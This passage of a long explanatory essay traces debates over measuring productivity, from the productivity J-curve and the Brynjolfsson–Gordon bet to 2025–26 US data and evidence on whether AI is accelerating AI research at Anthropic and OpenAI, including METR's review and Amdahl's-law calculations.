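| 5 | 0 | 104 | +6.1% | 104 |

A statistician who sees only sales would report a collapse in year 1 and a boom in year 5, but TFP, measured properly, never changed. The last column rises by $1 million a year, all of it the return on the hidden asset.

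Fernald had worked with an earlier model of the same kind, which he published in 2003 with Susanto Basu and two other economists. In simplified form it says:

measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − (hidden investment as a share of output × its growth) + (income from hidden capital as a share of output × growth of that capital)

If hidden investment is 3% of output and grows by 20% a year, while hidden capital earns 2% of output and grows by 10%, official TFP growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. If firms later hold the investment steady while the capital, now earning 4% of output, still grows by 5%, official TFP growth is 0.2 points too high.

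Fernald applied this to the early 2000s. When firms cut their spending on information technology after the dot-com boom, they probably also cut the reorganisation that went with it and moved staff back to work that statisticians count. That would have made productivity look higher than it was until about 2004, and lower than it was when spending picked up again. The model predicts that productivity growth slowed most after 2004 among heavy users of information technology, and it did. But one would also expect this if the gains from computers had run out.

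Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment from share prices, much as Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang had done for computers. They concluded that TFP was 11.3% above its official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The effect was large for software and smaller for computer hardware.

The gap widened too slowly after 2004 to explain the slowdown. It grew by about 0.3 points a year over the next 13 years, while Byrne and colleagues put the slowdown in TFP growth at about 1¼ points. Even if the gap had not widened at all in 1995–2004, the J-curve would explain only a quarter of the slowdown. If more than about three-tenths of the 11.3% gap had built up in those ten years, correcting for it would make the slowdown larger. Byrne and colleagues had also found that counting firms' spending on training, branding and organisation as investment left the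 TFP slowdown almost unchanged. They showed that such corrections make little difference over long periods. Once hidden investment has grown at a steady rate for long enough, hidden capital grows at that rate too, so omitting the investment from output largely offsets omitting the capital from inputs.

The more general objection is that the model can be used to excuse any disappointing figure. Anyone using it can attribute weak measured productivity to unseen investment by firms, and strong productivity to that investment paying off. The model also does not determine how long the delay should be. Fernald described a company that buys an expensive management system in the mid-1980s and spends a decade learning to use it, and another that reorganises as it buys. The first case calls for an equation with very long lags and the second for one with hardly any. Solow had made much the same complaint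 about Cohen and Zysman in 1987.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson answered part of this by estimating the size of the hidden investment. But their estimate depends on share prices, which also rise when firms gain market power or investors become too optimistic. Their model does at least imply that official growth should eventually exceed true growth, as the investment pays off. By 2017 American companies had been buying software for decades, but by these estimates official TFP was still falling further behind true TFP.

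## 2017 to 2026: the same dispute over AI and national productivity

The J-curve grew out of a puzzle about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) wrote that Solow's paradox had returned, with AI in place of the computer. AI's error rate on a standard photo-labelling test fell from over 30% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2017, and yearly investment in private AI companies grew more than eightfold from 2012 to 2016. Yet American productivity growth had more than halved since the mid-2000s.

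The paper sets out the four explanations that Syverson repeated in 2018. As an example of false hopes, it cites the 1967 prediction by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, that AI would be largely solved within a generation. Its examples of wasted effort are online ad targeting and automated trading, two of AI's most profitable uses by then, where much of one firm's gain is another's loss. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors thought delay explained most of the paradox, for much the same reasons David had given in 1990.

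They also had to answer Gordon, who expected slow growth to continue. Using American data since 1948, they found that productivity growth in one ten-year period barely predicts growth in the next. An extra percentage point of growth in one decade was associated with less than 0.1 extra points in the following one. This gives optimists only weak support, because seventy years of data contain only seven separate decades, too few to reveal a modest link. And if the last decade is no guide, the sensible forecast is the long-run average of about 2% a year, which doesn't depend on any assumption about AI.

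"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" (2017) gives rough estimates of how much AI could raise productivity. American private industry employed 3.5 million drivers in 2016. If self-driving vehicles cut that to 1.5 million, 120 million workers could produce what 122 million had, a gain of 1.7%, or 0.17 points a year over a decade. Replacing 60% of the 2.2 million people in call centres would add about 0.1 points a year more. Together, these gains would recover less than a fifth of the 1.5 points that annual productivity growth had lost. The paper emphasizes that these are only two uses among many, but it gives no date for the others.

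### A $400 bet

Brynjolfsson later bet Gordon that productivity in American private nonfarm business would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. They registered the $400 bet on the website Long Bets, and Brynjolfsson told Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that it was more about reputation than money. Gordon expected the pandemic to help productivity a little by pushing firms to digitise, according to *The coming productivity growth* (2021).

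Gordon based his case on recent productivity growth, which he said had averaged 1.1% a year in the 2010s. It would have to rise by more than 60% for Brynjolfsson to be right. This argument is recounted in the blog post *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a business partner of Brynjolfsson's. Gordon's baseline now looks too low. Syverson (2026) puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, which means Brynjolfsson needed a rise of only about a fifth.

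He is well ahead. Output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune (2026). He would win if growth averaged just under 1% a year from then on. Even if the trend fell back to 1.5%, he would have a nearly 80% chance of winning, assuming the quarterly noise of 2.5 points used earlier and no large revisions. Fourteen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were more cautious, putting his chances at 66% (*Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*).

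The bet's outcome depends only on how fast productivity grows, whatever the cause. Because 1.8% is below the long-run average in the 2017 paper, Gordon could lose even if AI contributed nothing.

### The take-off claim of February 2026

On 15 February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the AI take-off was finally visible. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) explains his reasoning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while a running estimate put growth in national output at 3.7% for the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson inferred that productivity must have jumped, since output had grown much faster than employment. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and said the country was moving from investing in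 AI to a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve. He added that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

Five days later the official figure for fourth-quarter output came in at 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. Working from output and total hours, Mint (2026) estimated productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%. The official numbers then moved as well:

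| When published (2026) | Growth in output per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | about 2.7% in 2025 | Brynjolfsson |
| After 20 February | about 1.9% in 2025 | Mint |
| 5 March | 2.8% in the fourth quarter, annualised | Bureau of Labor Statistics, first release |
| Later revision | 1.8% in the fourth quarter, annualised; 2.5% over the year to that quarter; 2.1% from the 2024 average to the 2025 average | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

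Both sides could feel they had been right, because "productivity growth in 2025" can be measured in two ways. In the revised figures, reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* (2026), productivity grew 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, close to Brynjolfsson's number. Average productivity in 2025 was 2.1% higher than in 2024, close to Mint's number. The second figure differs because it also reflects growth during 2024.

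In 1996, Greenspan had also announced an acceleration before the official figures confirmed it, but he distrusted the data and waited for them to change. Brynjolfsson relied on new data, and one of his two inputs was superseded within a week.

### What else could explain it

The day before Brynjolfsson's article appeared, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, adapted Solow's sentence, writing that AI was everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data. Mint objected that output had outgrown employment by at least two points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so a year like 2025 was not remarkable. This argument about detection resembles Filardo's warning in 1995 that an ordinary recovery can look like a new trend.

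Mint's remaining objections concern the cause. Stricter immigration policy had reduced the number of workers in relatively low-productivity jobs such as farming and construction. Suppose 90 office workers produce $100 an hour each and 10 farm workers produce $40 each. The average is $94, and if the farm workers leave, it rises about 6% to $100, though no individual worker has become more productive. Growth accountants handle this by adjusting for labour quality, as Gordon did with the 1990s figures.

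Spending on data centres had also pushed up output. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated that this spending and related investment accounted for about 90% of growth in national output in the first half of 2025, though his calculation didn't subtract imported equipment. The old distinction between making computers and using them applies here. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody does useful work with it, but Brynjolfsson's harvest depends on that work.

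### How much could AI use have added?

Mint also directly estimated generative AI's contribution to productivity, putting it at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points over the past year. Use of generative AI rose from 4.1% of American working hours in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, and workplace studies found that it raised productivity by 15–30% where people used it. Multiplying the 1.6-point rise by those gains gives about 0.24 to 0.48 points.

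This is the calculation Oliner and Sichel made from Krueger's wage data, and it has the same weakness. People who choose to use AI may be those whose work suits it, and a worker who saves an hour may spend it unproductively. Mint therefore called its estimate almost certainly too high. However, the rise in hours took well under a year, so a full year's growth at that pace would give a larger figure.

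Other estimates differ widely. The table draws on *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a running survey of the evidence, and *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026). The figures in the last column are calculated.

| Who | Based on | Effect on productivity | Roughly, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Projection of TFP growth | 0.01 points in 2025 | 0.01 |
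| Daron Acemoglu | Forecast made in 2024 | 0.5% over ten years | 0.05 |
| Mint | Hours of use times gain per hour | 0.25–0.5 points in a year | 0.25–0.5 |
| St. Louis Fed | Workers' reports of time saved | up to 1.1–1.3% since late 2022 | 0.4 |
| Survey of about 750 finance chiefs | Firms' revenue | 0.4–0.8% in 2025, depending on the sector | 0.4–0.8 |

If the larger estimates are right, AI accounts for much of the increase in productivity growth, which has been only 0.7 points a year faster since 2019 than in 2007–19. But the St. Louis Fed's estimate depends on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI, and such guesses can be badly wrong. In one trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

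Studies of single workplaces have found large gains from AI, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt's firm data showed for computers in the 1990s. Among 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%. But when Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys to official records for 25,000 Danish workers in jobs exposed to AI, they found no effect on pay or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out effects above 2%. Pay and hours don't measure output, so the Danish workers may have produced more, in which case the benefit went to their employers or customers.

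There is also new evidence for complementary investment. A study of more than 12,000 European firms estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, and that each extra percentage point of spending on training was associated with a further gain of 5.9 points. Because better firms may adopt AI first, the researchers matched European firms with comparable American ones and used the matches to predict adoption. That removes some of the bias, but the training result is as hard to believe as the 81% return on computers was, since firms that train their staff are probably better managed in other ways.

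Some of AI's gains may not appear in productivity statistics at all. Rogelberg cites a study of browsing data from 200,000 American households, which found that generative AI made online chores such as travel planning and job hunting 76 to 176% more efficient. The households spent the time they saved with friends or watching television. Byrne and colleagues had also treated the gains from free online services as falling outside the statistics.

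### Six thousand executives

In February 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research published *Firm Data on AI*, in which Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and eleven others surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the executives' firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it.

Press reports disagree on the survey's main figure. Imas summarises the paper as finding that over 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Rogelberg wrote "nearly 90%", and Mint reported that nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. Both figures could be accurate if the lower one counts only firms that saw no effect on either employment or productivity, since more firms would report no effect on productivity alone.

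The result, which journalists presented as Solow's paradox again, is compatible with a positive average effect. If 15% of firms had gained 4% and the rest nothing, productivity would have risen by 0.6%, which is of the same order as the estimates above. Executives are also poor judges of productivity gains. In the survey of finance chiefs, they perceived gains well above those implied by their firms' revenue. The executives in the four countries forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 percentage points a year. That would be a useful addition to growth, though less than half the acceleration of the late 1990s.

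### Furman changes his mind

On 5 March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first productivity figures for the fourth quarter of 2025, and Furman, who had doubted that AI was visible in the national data, sided with Brynjolfsson. According to Imas, he compared peaks of the business cycle, to avoid mistaking a recovery for a trend, and found productivity growth of 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025. That was the fastest of any cycle since 1973 except the dot-com boom. Output per hour was also 2.2% above the level the CBO had projected in January 2020. Furman also gave weight to the growing number of studies of businesses.

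The figures he used showed growth of 2.8% over the latest year, which the later revision lowered to 2.5%. The same thing happened to people who became believers in 2000, when the first figures for that year were much too high. Revisions affect Furman's peak-to-peak average less, because one quarter counts for little in six years. Still, a level 2.2% above the CBO's projection after six years means that growth exceeded the projection by less than 0.4 percentage points a year.

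Furman's two kinds of evidence also do not link faster growth to AI. The national averages suggest that growth is faster, and the business studies suggest that AI can raise productivity. Establishing that link would require showing that the faster growth came in the places and years in which firms used AI.

### What remains after adjusting for effort

A series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco gives a much gloomier picture. It takes TFP growth and subtracts an estimate of the part that comes from busier staff and machines. Luck reports in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that this adjusted TFP grew by 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites 0.2% a year from the same source and calls it a cleaner measure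 of labour productivity, although it measures TFP.

If adjusted TFP is flat, almost all of the 2.5% must have come from more capital per hour, changes in the workforce and busier firms. Bosworth and Triplett argued that computers could be useful and still leave TFP unchanged if firms paid their full value, and the same could be true of AI. A single year's TFP figure is also unreliable, and later revisions have changed some past estimates by more than two points.

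It is stronger evidence against Brynjolfsson's harvest. Near-zero TFP growth fits the J-curve's first phase, which he said was ending.

Researchers at the San Francisco Fed interpreted their own series hopefully in a May 2026 brief, which Bove (2026) summarises in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*. They noted that labour productivity also accelerated ahead of TFP from about mid-1996, and that the full gains appeared several years later. They suggested, conditionally, that the country might again be in the early stages of a boom. But this comparison has the same flaw as David's comparison with the dynamo, because it picks out a period of weak TFP that happened to precede a boom.

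Frey thinks AI will fall short even of the computer's brief productivity surge because its output is less reliable. A spreadsheet does its sums correctly, but a chatbot can produce a convincing legal citation to a case that does not exist, so someone with expertise has to check its work. He calls this a verification tax. His argument fits the evidence from customer support, where answers are easy to judge and gains were large. The size of the tax is unknown, though, and it will shrink wherever checking can be automated.

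### Too early to be generative AI?

Industry figures should help identify the cause, as they did in 2002. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the national pickup since late 2022. The full article, published by the Kansas City Fed, adds up industries' contributions from smallest to largest. The running total stays below zero until it covers about 64% of the economy, then climbs to 2.5 points a year, compared with 1.2 before the pandemic. A few industries therefore account for the gain, as in McKinsey's study of the 1990s.

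The two economists took the weak link as a sign that AI was still spreading, but it could equally have some other cause. Nobody has yet produced a result for AI like the one Stiroh found for heavy users of computers.

Staff at the Federal Reserve Board came to a similar conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who completed most of their analysis in June, judged that AI's effects on national productivity had been small so far. They wrote that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms were using it lightly or not at all. They still thought large and lasting effects were likely in the end.

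On the problem of timing, Daniel Rock, who co-invented the J-curve, thinks that the AI visible in today's statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too new to show up. The best direct evidence on 2010s machine learning goes against him. A 2023 study of firms' hiring, also in Imas's survey, found that companies that invested in AI up to 2018 grew faster in sales and employment but had no gain in sales per worker or TFP. The effect might have come after 2018, but by that reasoning any pickup in productivity could be attributed to AI, whenever it starts.

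Prices are also moving differently than in the late 1990s, when computers were getting cheaper very fast. Carollo and colleagues found that the prices of software, memory chips and other inputs to data centres had risen by enough to raise headline inflation. Firms are therefore getting less hardware for each dollar. David would have said that the price of the service is what counts, and that trend is better, since Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that AI models are becoming three times as efficient each year.

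With prices rising, the Federal Reserve also lacks the signal Greenspan relied on, low inflation alongside low unemployment. In February 2026 San Francisco Fed president Daly, in *The AI Moment?*, called AI's effect on growth uncertain and asked for early indicators from data and businesses. Her colleagues mostly thought it was too early to tell, and the Gulf Times article *The Fed is fixated on AI* contrasts them with Greenspan, who was willing to act on his hunch.

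### The figures of November 2026

On 5 November the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour had grown at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, with output up 3.7% and hours up 0.1%. Growth over the year was 2.1%, as the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* also reports. Second-quarter growth now stands at 2.1% as well, so the two quarters before it must have averaged only about 1.4%. Productivity in manufacturing, which led the boom of the 1990s, grew only 0.3% in the third quarter.

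The figures are preliminary, but even if they aren't revised, they don't establish that the trend has changed. Suppose the sceptic from the 1990s example again starts at 9 to 1 against a faster trend, and the trend is either 1.5% or 2.2%. After 27 quarters averaging 2.2%, with the same noise of 2.5 points, he would still put the odds at about 3 to 1 against. He learns less from each quarter because the gap between the two trends is smaller than in the 1990s.

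Pay, which helped Kahn and Rich detect the acceleration of the 1990s, gives him another reason to wait. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter, about half as fast as productivity. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In 2005 slow pay growth turned out to be an early sign that the boom was over. This time it may only mean that owners of capital are keeping more of the gains, in which case pay has become a worse guide to productivity than it was for Kahn and Rich.

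## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI has had little visible effect on national productivity, partly because most firms still use it lightly. That explanation doesn't apply to the companies that build AI, whose researchers work with it all day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both say that it speeds up their researchers.

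The dispute is over whether using AI systems in AI research makes AI improve faster than it otherwise would. As with the claims about computers, showing this requires evidence both that progress has sped up and that AI is the reason. People often confuse this claim with stronger ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from a technology that helps to improve itself to one that does so without any human help. They instead discuss a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps improving faster and faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. A tool that doubled the pace of research only once would speed up AI progress without causing a self-sustaining acceleration.

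### How much AI the companies use

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The count covers lines merged into the company's main codebase that its tracking could attribute to Claude. Some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than from people, so 80% probably understates Claude's share of the lines. The figure is a much weaker measure of Claude's share of the work, since an engineer still sets the goal and reviews the result.

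The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Counting lines of code is almost certain to show a gain, just as estimating a bank's output from its headcount was certain to miss one.

In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Some of the extra output was work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. Presumably nobody would have paid an engineer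 to spend that long on them, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, points out that on Anthropic's chart Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks and completed none of them autonomously.

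OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of one AI agent's running time, for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Because the figure counts running time, an agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to it as one that succeeds.

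The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which would have raised the number anyway. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't increase as fast as these measures.

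Naam used the same data to argue that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimated that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. In tests by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, Mythos Preview succeeded at that rate on three-hour coding tasks. He admits that the models and the tasks differ. A researcher may also step in because he has changed his mind, not because the agent was failing.

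### Half the work, five times as fast

Large gains on part of a job can produce a modest gain on the whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 50 go on coding, and AI makes the coding five times as fast. The project now takes 50 + 10 = 60 hours, so it goes 1.67 times as fast. If the coding took no time at all, the project would still take 50 hours and go only twice as fast. The general formula is

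overall speed = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ speed-up)

where the share is the part of the work that AI speeds up. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed of the whole project compared with doing it without AI.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 5 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 4.63 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.17 | 14.5 | 20 |

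The overall gain depends more on how much of the work AI speeds up than on how fast it does that part. If AI does half of the work five times faster, extending that speed-up to 80% of the work helps more than making the original half instantaneous. This limits what one of Anthropic's most striking results can show. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But this is one well-defined part of research, and doing it instantly would leave the rest of the work as slow as before.

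Much of the rest is judgement about what to try next. Anthropic's researchers selected 129 moments when a colleague had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the colleague's 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the human's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So models may still be poor at replacing a researcher's good decisions, even if they can often improve on the bad ones.

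The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same. Researchers can get more out of AI by choosing projects with more coding in them, but they previously thought those projects less worthwhile. New bottlenecks also appear. At Anthropic, people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and staff had far more new ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found a similar gap among software developers generally. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. If coding went 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times, the formula implies that coding was about 36% of the work of getting a release out, which is plausible. The weak downloads are harder to dismiss, because they suggest that many of the extra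 releases were of little use. Some trials of coding assistants found large gains, but one found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with them.

AI research also depends on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its products. Growth accounting weights labour by its share of cost. With a weight of one third, making researchers 1.6 times as productive without adding computing power would make research 1.6^(1/3), or about 1.17, times as fast.

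Benjamin Todd reached nearly the same number in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had estimated that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and Todd preferred this to the researchers' own claim of four times. A 1.6-fold gain would make AI progress overall about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic itself estimated that even a fourfold gain would make progress less than twice as fast.

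### What the capability indexes show

The usual measure of results is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from 37 benchmarks. Benchmarks have no natural unit, so whether progress counts as accelerating depends on the scale. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, a chart in hours curves steeply upward even though the growth rate is constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore uses the logarithm of task length. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points on its index correspond to roughly one doubling of task length, so steady growth of 15 points a year means about three doublings a year.

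Scores on the index did start rising faster, but too early for AI agents to be the cause. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, ten months after the change. Since then the pace among publicly released models has hardly changed. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 150 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

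Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which Todd thinks gives more weight to coding and to long tasks done by agents. On that version, Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months. Todd thought this was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training. He did not think the researchers had gained enough from AI to explain it.

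In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, or safety report, that reported no sustained doubling of progress caused by AI. But estimates of the speed-up were rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in that card and about 1.7 times in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

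### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they announced on 5 November that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR widened the range to about 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that the company had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the historical rate.

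METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which counts against one of Todd's two favoured explanations. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

The result depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. thezvi, who thinks the acceleration is real and was obvious earlier, concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. The comparison is fair only if METR dated old and new models the same way. If a chart dates older models by release and the newest by the end of training, the newest could appear three months early. A year's progress would then seem to have taken nine months, making the pace look 1.33 times as fast even if it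 had not changed.

METR itself also pointed out that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Todd had noted that Anthropic used to lag on Epoch's index, so some of its recent speed may be catching up. If the company's normal pace were 20% faster than the one METR used for comparison, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6.

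The claim about what caused the speed-up is harder to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

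A rough version of growth accounting shows what METR's central figures would require. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that Epoch's index rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling, and assume the same for algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing a given level of capability needs. Economists usually calculate algorithmic progress the way they calculate TFP, as the growth that computing power doesn't explain. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled. If Anthropic's index behaves like Epoch's, the contributions are:

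| Points a year | Earlier pace | At 1.9 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Algorithms | 7.1 | 22.3 |
| Total | 16.9 | 32.1 |

The earlier total is close to the 15 points that Epoch recorded. Training compute did not accelerate, so the extra 15.2 points must all come from algorithms. If AI caused 80% of them, it made algorithmic progress about 2.7 times as fast. If labour has a weight of one third, researchers would have to be about 20 times as productive as they would be without AI, since 2.7 is roughly the cube root of 20.

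That is more than even Anthropic's staff claimed. Those who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. For a speed-up of 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same steps give a figure of about four times, which is much easier to believe. The weight of one third may be wrong, though. If agents also design better experiments, so that researchers learn more from each hour of computing, some of the gain could come from that instead of from faster researchers. The calculation makes the lower half of METR's range look more likely, though it doesn't refute METR, and AI may be doing something that the formula misses.

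The report still changed opinions. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. If that threshold means a sustained doubling caused by AI, METR's central figures fall slightly short of it, since attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi thought that people who revised their views in November should have done so months earlier, and that some were now overcorrecting.

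### How strong the loop would have to be

In September, Cunningham of METR and colleagues calculated whether such gains could sustain themselves. An extra point on Epoch's index makes researchers more effective, more research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms raise the index again. The acceleration sustains itself if one point leads to at least one more.

They assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both tripled each year, so 1% more effort had produced about 1% more efficiency. Since 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, gaining a point takes about 15% more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for that gain to lead to another point, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

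The actual figure was lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff had since become four times as productive, the gain was about 9% per point. At that rate, each point leads to about 0.6 of another, then 0.35, and so on, and the effect dies out after a total of a little under two and a half points. With Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 times instead of four, the gain is about 3% per point, and the loop would have to be five times as strong to sustain itself. Naam's own calculation put it at five to ten times.

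The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when one counts every stage of development, including work done after a model's initial training. That estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the gain of 9%. But if research effort had grown fivefold a year, the threshold would be about 23%. Effort is probably growing faster than it was, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

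AI development could speed up and then slow again if AI improves only some of the steps involved, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each cost $50 million, and agents cut the cost of one to $5 million. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million, a 1.8-fold gain, but further work on that step can save at most another $5 million. Any larger saving has to come from the other step. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may soon improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and optimising code, but more slowly at the messier work that most of the economy needs.

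### Explaining the gap

AI use inside the companies has grown many times over, but even METR's figure shows results only doubling, and the public index shows no change in pace since agents came into use. The explanations for this gap resemble those that economists gave for computers.

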